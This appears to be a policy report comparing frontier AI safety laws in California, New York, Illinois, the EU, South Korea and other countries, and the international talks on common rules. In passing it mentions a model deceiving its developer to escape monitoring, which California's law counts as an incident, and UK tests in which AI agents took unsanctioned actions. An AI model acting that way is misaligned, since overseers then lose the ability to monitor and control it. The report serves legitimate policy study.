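| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| **Compute threshold** | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 operations, with exceptions in both directions |
| **Revenue test** | Above $500 million a year for most duties | Above $500 million a year for most duties | None |
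| **Safety framework** | Company must publish and follow it | Company must publish and follow it | Signatory must follow it and give it to the AI Office, but publish a summary only where necessary |
| **Outside evaluation** | Optional, but company must disclose how far it used any | Optional, but company must disclose how far it used any | Expected before release, with exceptions |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
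| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European and Californian rules differ most in their penalties. A developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion could in theory face a European fine of $600 million, while California could fine it at most $1 million per violation.

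The European rules also cover more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so the true numbers are probably higher.

New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than all but one of the Code's, but deadlines matter less than what a company has to report. In California, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A Code signatory must report the same theft within five days even if nobody is hurt. Loss of control also counts in California only if it causes death or injury. However, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

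California requires more than Europe in two respects. Large developers must publish their frameworks and can be fined for breaking their published commitments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Lawyers still disagree about how far the AI Act applies to such models.

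Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its law, SB 315, uses California's threshold and revenue test but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires an audit, and the AI Act does not require outside evaluation. According to METR, the Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the required procedures but does not judge whether its models are safe.

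### What California took from Europe

The most direct evidence of borrowing is in *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It states that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report". Newsom had commissioned the Working Group report after vetoing SB 1047.

The sentence comes in a discussion of which developers the law should cover, where the committee quotes the working group's praise for the AI Act's flexibility in letting regulators look beyond the compute threshold. An earlier version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general some similar power to adjust the law's scope, but legislators removed it. The state's Department of Technology now only recommends new definitions each year, with its first report due by 1 January 2027.

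The law's findings do not mention Europe. They cite the working group and note that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. Anthropic likewise told legislators in its letter of support that the bill would formalise what it and many competitors already did. European standards could still have an indirect influence, because SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how it incorporates international standards. But when the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must align them with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes, while it only has to consider international thresholds.

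CSIS doubts that the similarities reflect a Brussels effect, arguing that the American and European rules evolved together. It traces the compute threshold to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set it at 10^26 operations. EU negotiators used that order as a benchmark while working on their own model rules. Some people were also involved in both efforts. Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 before chairing work on the Code's safety chapter, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped write both the Code's transparency chapter and the California working group's report.

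One of the paper's two authors, Laura Caroli, advises a political group in the European Parliament, so she has little obvious reason to play down European influence. But the paper also urges Washington to adopt rules like California's and not to regard them as European imports, which is a convenient position when addressing an administration hostile to European regulation. Still, the documents support most of the argument. EU negotiators took the threshold from Washington and lowered it to a tenth of its original level, and European ideas about scope then influenced a bill in Sacramento. This influence in both directions looks more like Crum's experimentalism than Bradford's theory.

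### OpenAI's proposal to count the Code as compliance

In Bradford's account, exporters who already meet a European standard ask their own governments to impose it on domestic rivals. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, instead wrote to Newsom in August 2025 that California should treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025) argued in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that a state could not match the testing national bodies could do.

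A company that fully complies with the EU's Code of Practice gets no formal credit for it in California, New York or Illinois, although it can reuse much of the work. California's SB 53 lets state officials accept only federal rules as equivalent, and only for incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act has a similar clause for federal rules, according to Davis Polk. Illinois's SB 315 also allows equivalence for risk mitigation and audits, but again only with federal rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

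A different Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have given developers legal credit for agreeing to EU safety requirements. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would have shielded them from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A developer could qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, provided that it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. On this wording, agreeing to those requirements seems to have been enough, even if the developer then failed to meet them.

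PPC Land reported that OpenAI backed the bill. It stalled, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* records that the state senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. The bill was the most explicit attempt to write European AI rules into American law, and it would have used them to protect developers from lawsuits. It came a few months after the EU withdrew its own proposal to make such lawsuits easier.

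### Whether California now sets the standard

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) argued in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that it could also guide governments abroad. In their view, only California and the federal government were well placed to bind frontier developers, because so many of the companies are based in the state.

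New York's RAISE Act moved closer to California's SB 53 as it was revised. As first passed, it carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offences. An earlier text also barred developers from deploying high-risk models. The final version dropped that ban, cut the penalties and adopted California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, although METR considers New York's framework rules more detailed. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states moved towards a version that industry could accept once one large state had settled on it.

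California has also kept adding to its rules. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on third-party audits (MLex, *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits*, 2026). One creates a voluntary tier of auditors with government credentials, and the other creates a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. But on 18 September Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend policies on compulsory independent verification, auditors based inside companies and "kill switches" (an idea that had helped defeat SB 1047). Two months later the state announced its next steps in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which refers to "mandatory safety standards and oversight".

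OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI control company, who thought the added cost could protect OpenAI from smaller rivals but the safeguards might be necessary anyway. If California adopts the proposal, it will have an explicit rule for the stage of development where European law is most uncertain.

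The claim that California sets the standard is strongest for published safety frameworks. California can fine a company for not publishing one, while the Code normally calls for only a summary, and sometimes not even that. The claim is much weaker for supervision, because SB 53 gives no state official the Commission's powers to test a model or order a company to withdraw it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance around the world. This is plausible, but the clear examples of imitation so far are American.

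### Colorado's high-risk law

Colorado's AI law, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was the American law that most resembled the AI Act's high-risk rules, but it had little to do with frontier models. It applied to "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required companies that built or used these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most companies that used them also had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. Polis signed it with reservations, chiefly that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation.

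The duties were due to start in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators postponed them to the end of June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one. The new version, which takes effect in January 2027, focuses on telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision about them.

Some critics of the original approach did point to Europe. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, warned in a February 2025 essay, *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, that Colorado and other states were importing the European model. The administration gave a different reason when it singled out Colorado in its December 2025 executive order on state AI laws. It claimed that a ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results.

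Colorado delayed its law three months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so Europe's delay is unlikely to explain Colorado's. A likelier explanation for both delays is that the laws imposed duties on large numbers of ordinary businesses that use AI, many of which had never done anything like an impact assessment. SB 53 applies to a handful of very large companies that had mostly written their frameworks already, so it had fewer opponents and compliance cost less.

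### Pressure on Brussels and on the states

The Trump administration attacked European digital rules months before the Omnibus. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and complained about the burden on American technology companies. The same week, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, though Virkkunen denied that American pressure was the reason. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice, Bloomberg reported. In November, days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to looser digital rules.

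The American objections don't closely match the rules on which the EU retreated. The American letter objected to the Code, which the Commission published anyway and now relies on when it questions developers. The rules that the EU postponed, on hiring software and medical devices, were a bigger concern for European companies. Lutnick complained mainly about laws on online platforms and competition. American pressure may still have strengthened the general case for deregulation, or made the drafters of the Code more cautious, but either effect would be hard to see from outside.

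The administration has also rejected centralised international control of AI, as Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the United Nations in September 2025. At home it has tried to stop the states from regulating AI, and CSIS describes a series of attempts. Congress considered and then dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025. The December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict federal funding for states whose laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft in June, the Great American AI Act, combined a three-year override with safety duties for frontier developers much like those in state laws.

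By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress could override it. If Congress did so without passing a replacement, the EU would again be the main source of binding rules for American frontier developers, whereas a strong federal replacement would make European requirements matter less.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

Mythos, the Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack capabilities, seems to have influenced the administration more than any foreign law. CSIS reports that after Mythos's restricted release in April 2026, the White House briefly considered requiring developers to prove that their most capable models were safe before release. In June it instead issued an order that set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. That same month it used export controls to block non-US citizens from using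 Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

On 29 September, the day before Newsom's deadline for signing state bills, companies and President Trump signed a broader agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a set of voluntary commitments. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described "growing tension" in American AI governance at the end of that month. The Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what the standards require.

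The accord calls for auditors a year before Illinois requires them, and it includes Meta, which refused to sign the Code. But its commitments are voluntary, whereas Illinois can penalise a company that fails to obtain an audit. The accord's effect will depend heavily on whether the January standards cover testing for dangerous capabilities or only a company's internal paperwork.

Congress was considering stricter measures by early December. Transformer (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compares three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

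- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

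Parts of these proposals go well beyond European law. Under the AI Act, a developer gives regulators its reasoning but does not need their permission to release a model. The SAFE AI Act's liability clause would address the problem that the EU left to national courts when it withdrew its directive. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, a marked change from the June draft, which Trahan released with the Republican Jay Obernolte. None had become law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed.

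### Europe's retreat as an argument

The argument that even the EU was retreating from its AI law played no visible part in the making of America's frontier AI laws, though opponents could have used it. California legislators finished SB 53 before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that parts of the bill were cut because of opponents' concerns. New York amended the RAISE Act while the Omnibus was going through the European Parliament, but did so to match California. Illinois went further in the same period and approved compulsory audits, despite the European delay.

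The Omnibus was a poor argument against these state laws because the EU had kept the rules that most resemble them. Federal opponents of state regulation instead complained about red tape and the race with China. Supporters also had reason not to cite Europe, because a bill that looked European would have been harder to pass. In August 2025, OpenAI did use European rules to argue that California should do less, but its argument relied on the Code being demanding enough to replace state law.

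## How far other countries copied the model rules

Governments outside the EU and the United States have borrowed much from the AI Act, but mostly from the high-risk rules that the EU has since postponed. Few have written binding rules for the most capable models. South Korea has come closest, with a law that took effect in January 2026 and uses the American computing threshold. Several other countries test frontier models but place no obligations on developers, and a few have strict bills that their parliaments have not passed.

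### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Schwab and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on the de jure Brussels effect. In June and July 2026 they searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of 20 jurisdictions for provisions on general-purpose AI. The sample covers the EU, France, Germany, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They call these "AI middle powers" because they host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers.

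The team looked for duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test a model or check claims about it, prohibitions (and any means of detecting breaches), and duties to report serious incidents. It had no separate category for published safety frameworks or model security, the other two parts of the frontier safety norm.

The researchers also recorded where rules were missing. They counted a "confirmed absence" only after they had searched every type of official source and asked an outside expert, who had nothing to add. If they could not finish the search, they marked the result as uncertain. Most trackers of AI law list only existing rules, so a blank could mean that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. A search with more resources might still find rules in some of the 205 cases counted as absences.

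The team found 382 provisions, of which 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law.

Testing rules are weaker still. The team found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, only six of them binding. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering a choice between the two. Most name a kind of test but set no standard for passing it. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that can evaluate models, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, no binding rule in force requires model providers to report serious incidents.

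These figures describe the rules as of 30 July 2026 and cannot show what caused those rules. A clause that resembles the AI Act may come from the Act itself or from a source that both drafters used, such as the G7's 2023 Hiroshima Process on advanced AI. The researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They also chose the countries deliberately, so the percentages do not represent the world.

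### The part that others copied

Schwab and colleagues found that countries other than Korea had adopted the Act's high-risk category, but that none had adopted its category of general-purpose AI models by name. Testing duties therefore usually depend on a system's purpose, and they fall slightly more often on companies that use AI than on those that supply it. Seventeen jurisdictions define some form of general-purpose AI, but most define it by what it produces, as in "generative AI", rather than by how capable it is.

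Other countries have thus mostly copied the part of the Act that the EU delayed. Timing probably explains some of this. The high-risk rules were public more than two years before the model rules, and Canada and Brazil introduced their bills in between. Most governments can also regulate the use of AI more easily than its development. Kenya's banking supervisor, for example, already has authority over Kenyan banks but not over a developer in San Francisco. About four in five of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they took on AI.

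The EU's delay leaves countries that copied its high-risk rules without a European example to follow, but this matters little for frontier safety. Korea's equivalent duties, for example, took effect more than 22 months before the main European ones are due to start.

### South Korea

South Korea passed its AI Framework Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) argues that Korea modelled the law on the EU's AI Act but made it less strict. According to Park, the science ministry wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, and it had to win over activist groups and progressive lawmakers who favoured strong safeguards.

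South Korea's Act has one category based on use and another based on computing power, and a system can fall into both, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out. The uses that make a system "high-impact" include hiring, loan assessments, medical devices and grading pupils, according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). This list resembles the EU's high-risk list, although Park traces the term "high-impact" to a Canadian bill.

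The second category, "high-performance" AI, starts at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cited the American figure as an example of foreign practice and mentioned the European one only in a note. To qualify, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. A model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk in Europe but falls outside the Korean category. By Epoch AI's count, most of the models above the European threshold fall between the two thresholds.

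Korea thus combined a European structure with a Canadian term and an American number, which fits Crum's experimentalism better than a pure Brussels effect.

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether Korea requires developers to test their models. They say in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but in the body of the paper they count Article 30 of the Korean Act as such a requirement. The abstract is probably right. In the English version published by KLRI, a Korean legal research institute, Article 30 is headed "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which suggests that it offers developers help rather than imposing a duty on them. Anda Bologa, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, also describes outside certification in Korea as optional. Schwab and colleagues relied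 on AI-assisted translation for Korean texts, which may have contributed to the inconsistency.

Article 32 of South Korea's act sets the binding duty for the most powerful systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the ministry. Companies would find this hard to do without any testing, but the duty to test is less explicit than in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Korea has therefore adopted the risk-assessment part of the European model rules, in a looser form and for fewer models.

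Incident reporting rules may follow. A draft notice described by the law firm Baker Botts would require companies to report serious incidents within seven days. Schwab and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that a draft notice for high-performance AI was still out for consultation.

Korea's penalties are far smaller than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), and a company that neglects its safety duty seems to risk a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. On 17 September 2025 the ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year after the Act took effect, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Min's opinion article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* (2025) quotes ministry documents that sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Asia News Network's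 *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* adds that the ministry would not carry out investigations during the grace period either.

The Korean ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The EU's model rules also applied for a year before the Commission could punish violations, so Korea's grace period alone is weak evidence of retreat. The small fine is stronger evidence, because a large developer could easily pay it.

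Companies have also struggled to work out what the Act requires. Park criticises the ministry for using secondary rules to change the law's logic. Under those rules, developers may have to protect the sophisticated companies that buy their systems, even when those companies control how the AI operates. A presidential council has called for amendments. In November 2026 a Korean lawyer complained that it was still unclear who had which duties, and that victims lacked adequate procedures for redress when an AI system acting on its own caused an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*).

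### Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom

Schwab and colleagues group these three countries together because in each, the government builds the capacity to test AI and developers take part by agreement.

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 that promotes development and relies on guidance and cooperation. The researchers found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them binding. But these provisions may have more force than their legal status suggests, since a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI also requires suppliers to complete checks before release and again after a major model update. It applies only to companies that sell to the government, but frontier developers that want these contracts have a reason to produce evidence for the checks.

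Canada came closer to copying the EU. Its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, would have created general rules for high-impact systems, but it lapsed when the government prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025. Canada has since focused on testing, and its 2026 strategy commits it to expanding its AI safety institute. An expert interviewed for the study did not expect the government to return to a general AI law, because its priority was commercialisation. Canada also has a voluntary code, but the expert thought it had little influence because major frontier developers had not signed it.

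In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. Two years later, the UK still had no general AI statute. Its 12 binding provisions are all in laws on online safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on a model provider. The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the most extensive testing expertise in the sample, but it depends on companies to submit their models and cannot order them to change anything. In July 2026, it disclosed 19 cases, across 10 evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action during tests.

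### Brazil, Kenya and Chile

Some of the most demanding proposals come from countries with small AI industries. Brazil's general AI bill dates from 2023 and sorts systems by risk, much as the AI Act does. The Senate approved it in December 2024, after industry had won weaker rules for high-risk systems, but it had not become law by the end of July 2026. It would require providers to report serious incidents by a deadline that regulators would set.

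Brazil has no general AI law, so its 18 binding provisions come from other laws and cover matters such as the courts' own use of AI and synthetic material in election campaigns. One requires public bodies to report AI incidents in the judiciary within 72 hours. Only two other provisions in the study, both European, specify a deadline and a consequence for missing it. A country can therefore write a complete reporting duty without such a law, although this one does not apply to model developers.

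Kenya's AI bill, dated 19 February 2026, would place mandatory duties on providers, have a regulator accredit AI auditors and create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers. The bill was still in committee when the researchers finished their work. They noticed that countries with larger AI industries tended to choose voluntary rules, but the researchers did not establish why. One possible reason is that governments face less domestic opposition to strict rules when their countries have few AI companies.

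Chile shows that a close copy of the AI Act can also fail. One expert described the government's revised bill as closely modelled on the Act, and academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill, and two Chilean experts expected it to go no further in its present form.

### Whether Europe's delay played a part

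The order of events rules out the Omnibus as the cause of several of these decisions.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Brazil's Senate approves its AI bill, and South Korea's National Assembly passes its AI Act |
| January 2025 | Canada's bill lapses |
| May 2025 | Japan passes its AI law |
| September 2025 | South Korea announces a grace period on fines |
| **November 2025** | **The Commission proposes the Omnibus** |
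| December 2025 | Vietnam passes a general AI law |
| February 2026 | Kenya's AI bill appears |
| March 2026 | A new government takes office in Chile and does not back the AI bill |

Canada, Japan and Korea had chosen lighter approaches before the Commission proposed a delay. But the Draghi report and the "stop the clock" campaign had already made European doubts public, so Korean officials could have known of them when they planned their grace period. Park treats the Omnibus as one sign of a worldwide shift towards lighter regulation, along with the end of Canada's bill and the Trump administration's attempt to block state AI laws. Park considers that shift one reason for Korea's change of course, so in this account Europe is part of the trend rather than its source.

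Vietnam and Kenya moved towards broad AI laws after the EU announced its retreat, so the retreat did not discredit such laws everywhere. But both countries might have chosen stricter rules without it.

Further European delays could have more influence in Korea. Korean officials said they might extend the grace period depending on how international standards and market conditions developed. If the EU postponed its high-risk rules again in 2027, Korean companies could cite the delay to ask for more time.

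### Relying on European law instead of copying it

Bologa's study for CEPA found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting frameworks similar to the AI Act. It is out of date on Canada, whose bill it describes as still under consideration, and it uses a strict standard for similarity. Bologa acknowledges that Korea borrowed the EU's language of risk and transparency but says it left out the heavy checks before launch. Her reasons for the lack of imitators include the Act's complexity and the cost of those checks for start-ups. These objections apply mainly to the high-risk rules, so they explain less well why so few countries copied the model rules.

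Counting imitators also misses countries that adopt the European law itself. Norway, which is outside the EU but closely tied to its single market, is incorporating the AI Act into its own law, according to Bologa. The Act is spreading there by treaty rather than through the market pressure Bradford describes.

Switzerland has chosen to make targeted changes to existing laws. Schwab and colleagues found only one Swiss instrument on general-purpose AI, and an expert reviewer attributed the gap to Switzerland's reliance on the AI Act's reach outside the EU. For frontier models, this is a reasonable risk as long as developers sell the same model in Switzerland as in the EU. But Swiss officials have no right to the developer's Model Report and cannot order the developer to withdraw the model, so Switzerland depends on the AI Office to enforce rules that Switzerland has no vote on.

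The Act can affect African companies even if their own governments do nothing. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, examine how this might happen in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. If a European lender relies on credit scores produced in Lagos, the Nigerian supplier may come directly under the Act. A supplier outside the Act's scope may still have to provide evidence of testing, data quality and human oversight if a European customer's contract requires it. South African firms could face such demands even though Schwab and colleagues found no South African provision on general-purpose AI.

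Okoro and Radeljić worked from legal texts and hypothetical cases, so they show how the pressure could spread but not how many companies have changed their behaviour. They also say important requirements for high-risk systems apply from August 2026, overlooking the postponement. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the delay removes much of the immediate legal pressure in their main example. The European retreat probably matters more for these suppliers than for any frontier developer.

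Korean companies face both Korean and EU rules. When the Commission began enforcing the model rules, people in the Korean industry expected little extra effect at home because Korea already had its own Act, but they considered preparation essential for companies expanding abroad (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"*).

### Whether these countries can constrain frontier developers

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks that countries without a frontier developer should stop trying to constrain developers elsewhere. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the AI Act was the leading attempt to do so, but it has faltered, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement. International agreements cannot bind a US government that treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Rules with effects abroad used to work partly because few people paid attention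 to them, and AI now attracts far too much attention for that. Leicht concludes that these countries should concentrate on how people and organisations use AI within their borders.

Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries already do so. The great majority of the provisions they found concern subjects such as public purchasing, online platforms and banks' use of AI. The researchers see this as deliberate and not necessarily a failure to regulate models.

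They also think these countries have more leverage than they use. A government with a testing institute could attach legal consequences to its findings without waiting for an international agreement. Several large economies could demand the same safety evidence when they buy AI, which would give developers everywhere a reason to produce it. A country could also record incidents under the Code of Practice's categories and share them with the AI Office, as Iradukunda has suggested.

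The reply is strongest on purchasing, because a government can refuse to buy a model even if it has no power over the developer. It is weaker on testing institutes, because a developer that may cooperate with a voluntary scheme might stay out of a small market if the law required it to submit its models.

Leicht's point about delay fits the high-risk rules much better than the model rules, which the Commission began enforcing on schedule. His doubts about political support are harder to dismiss, because the Commission has not yet fined a frontier developer or ordered one to change a model. Sending evidence to Brussels, as Iradukunda suggests, likewise helps only if the AI Office is willing to act on it, which remains uncertain.

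## Europe's position in negotiations on global AI safety rules

Few governments acting alone can make a frontier developer do anything, so several tried to negotiate common rules in the autumn of 2026. The EU took part less than two months after postponing much of its own AI law. There is little sign so far that loosening rules at home has weakened its authority to propose strict ones or made it easier for other governments to agree with it. This is probably because the EU loosened rules on matters such as hiring software and medical devices, while the negotiations are about frontier models.

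No treaty in force covers frontier safety. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, examined 13 documents on AI from the EU and other international bodies, and the AI Act was the only binding regulation among them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general terms. The EU and 18 countries had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it. Golpayegani and colleagues also point out that most international law addresses governments, not companies. A treaty on frontier models would therefore need domestic laws to carry it out, and the EU already has such a law in the AI Act.

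### What the EU sought

On 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for "pacing" frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Her technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, then pledged in a speech to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance, according to a Politico report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Virkkunen acknowledged that Washington opposed international regulation because it feared harm to innovation, but said the right kind of regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. She also called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations.

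Virkkunen has said that the EU is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The G7 includes the United States but not China, so it could agree on rules for most leading developers but not all. The G20 includes both countries but works by consensus, so either could block an agreement. Nearly every country belongs to the UN, but the EU itself has no vote in the General Assembly.

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His administration does accept some international cooperation, since it leads its own AI alliance. But Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported in November that its plans for the alliance had met opposition in Europe.

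The EU renewed its push for global rules after the US midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, Brussels hoped that a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make a pact more likely. Von der Leyen saw Congress as a possible partner in talks but expected progress to be slow.

The elections probably help less than that suggests. The president conducts American foreign policy, so a friendly Congress cannot conclude an agreement that Trump refuses to negotiate. Congress could pass one of the frontier AI bills already before it, but he could veto the bill.

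### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The broadest initiative of the autumn came from Norway and Finland, of which only Finland is in the EU. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began contacting other leaders after Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (*KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

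On 21 September, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint statement. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks.
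2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help every region get access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed the call at its launch, as did von der Leyen. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed 21 countries a day later and reported that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were absent. The call therefore lacked the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, and most of the EU, since only eight of the 27 member states were on the original list. President Macron told the UN that France intended to take part in the race to build frontier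 models, but he also wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use.

Much of the call resembles the EU's rules for systemic-risk models, especially on outside evaluation and incident reporting. It goes further than the Code of Practice by allowing no exceptions to outside evaluation. It would also have states meet when models reach agreed capability levels, whereas the AI Act relies mainly on a computing threshold.

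The text calls for companies to adopt protocols that include "mandatory" testing, but does not specify who would require it or what would happen to a company that refused. In the Future of Life Institute's response, Anthony Aguirre welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN but wrote that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

### Canada's board and Britain's compact

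Canada has proposed a permanent body, the Technology Stability Board. AI minister Evan Solomon said it would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He had raised the idea with his G7 counterparts and discussed AI safety with other G20 countries. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the board to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney once chaired.

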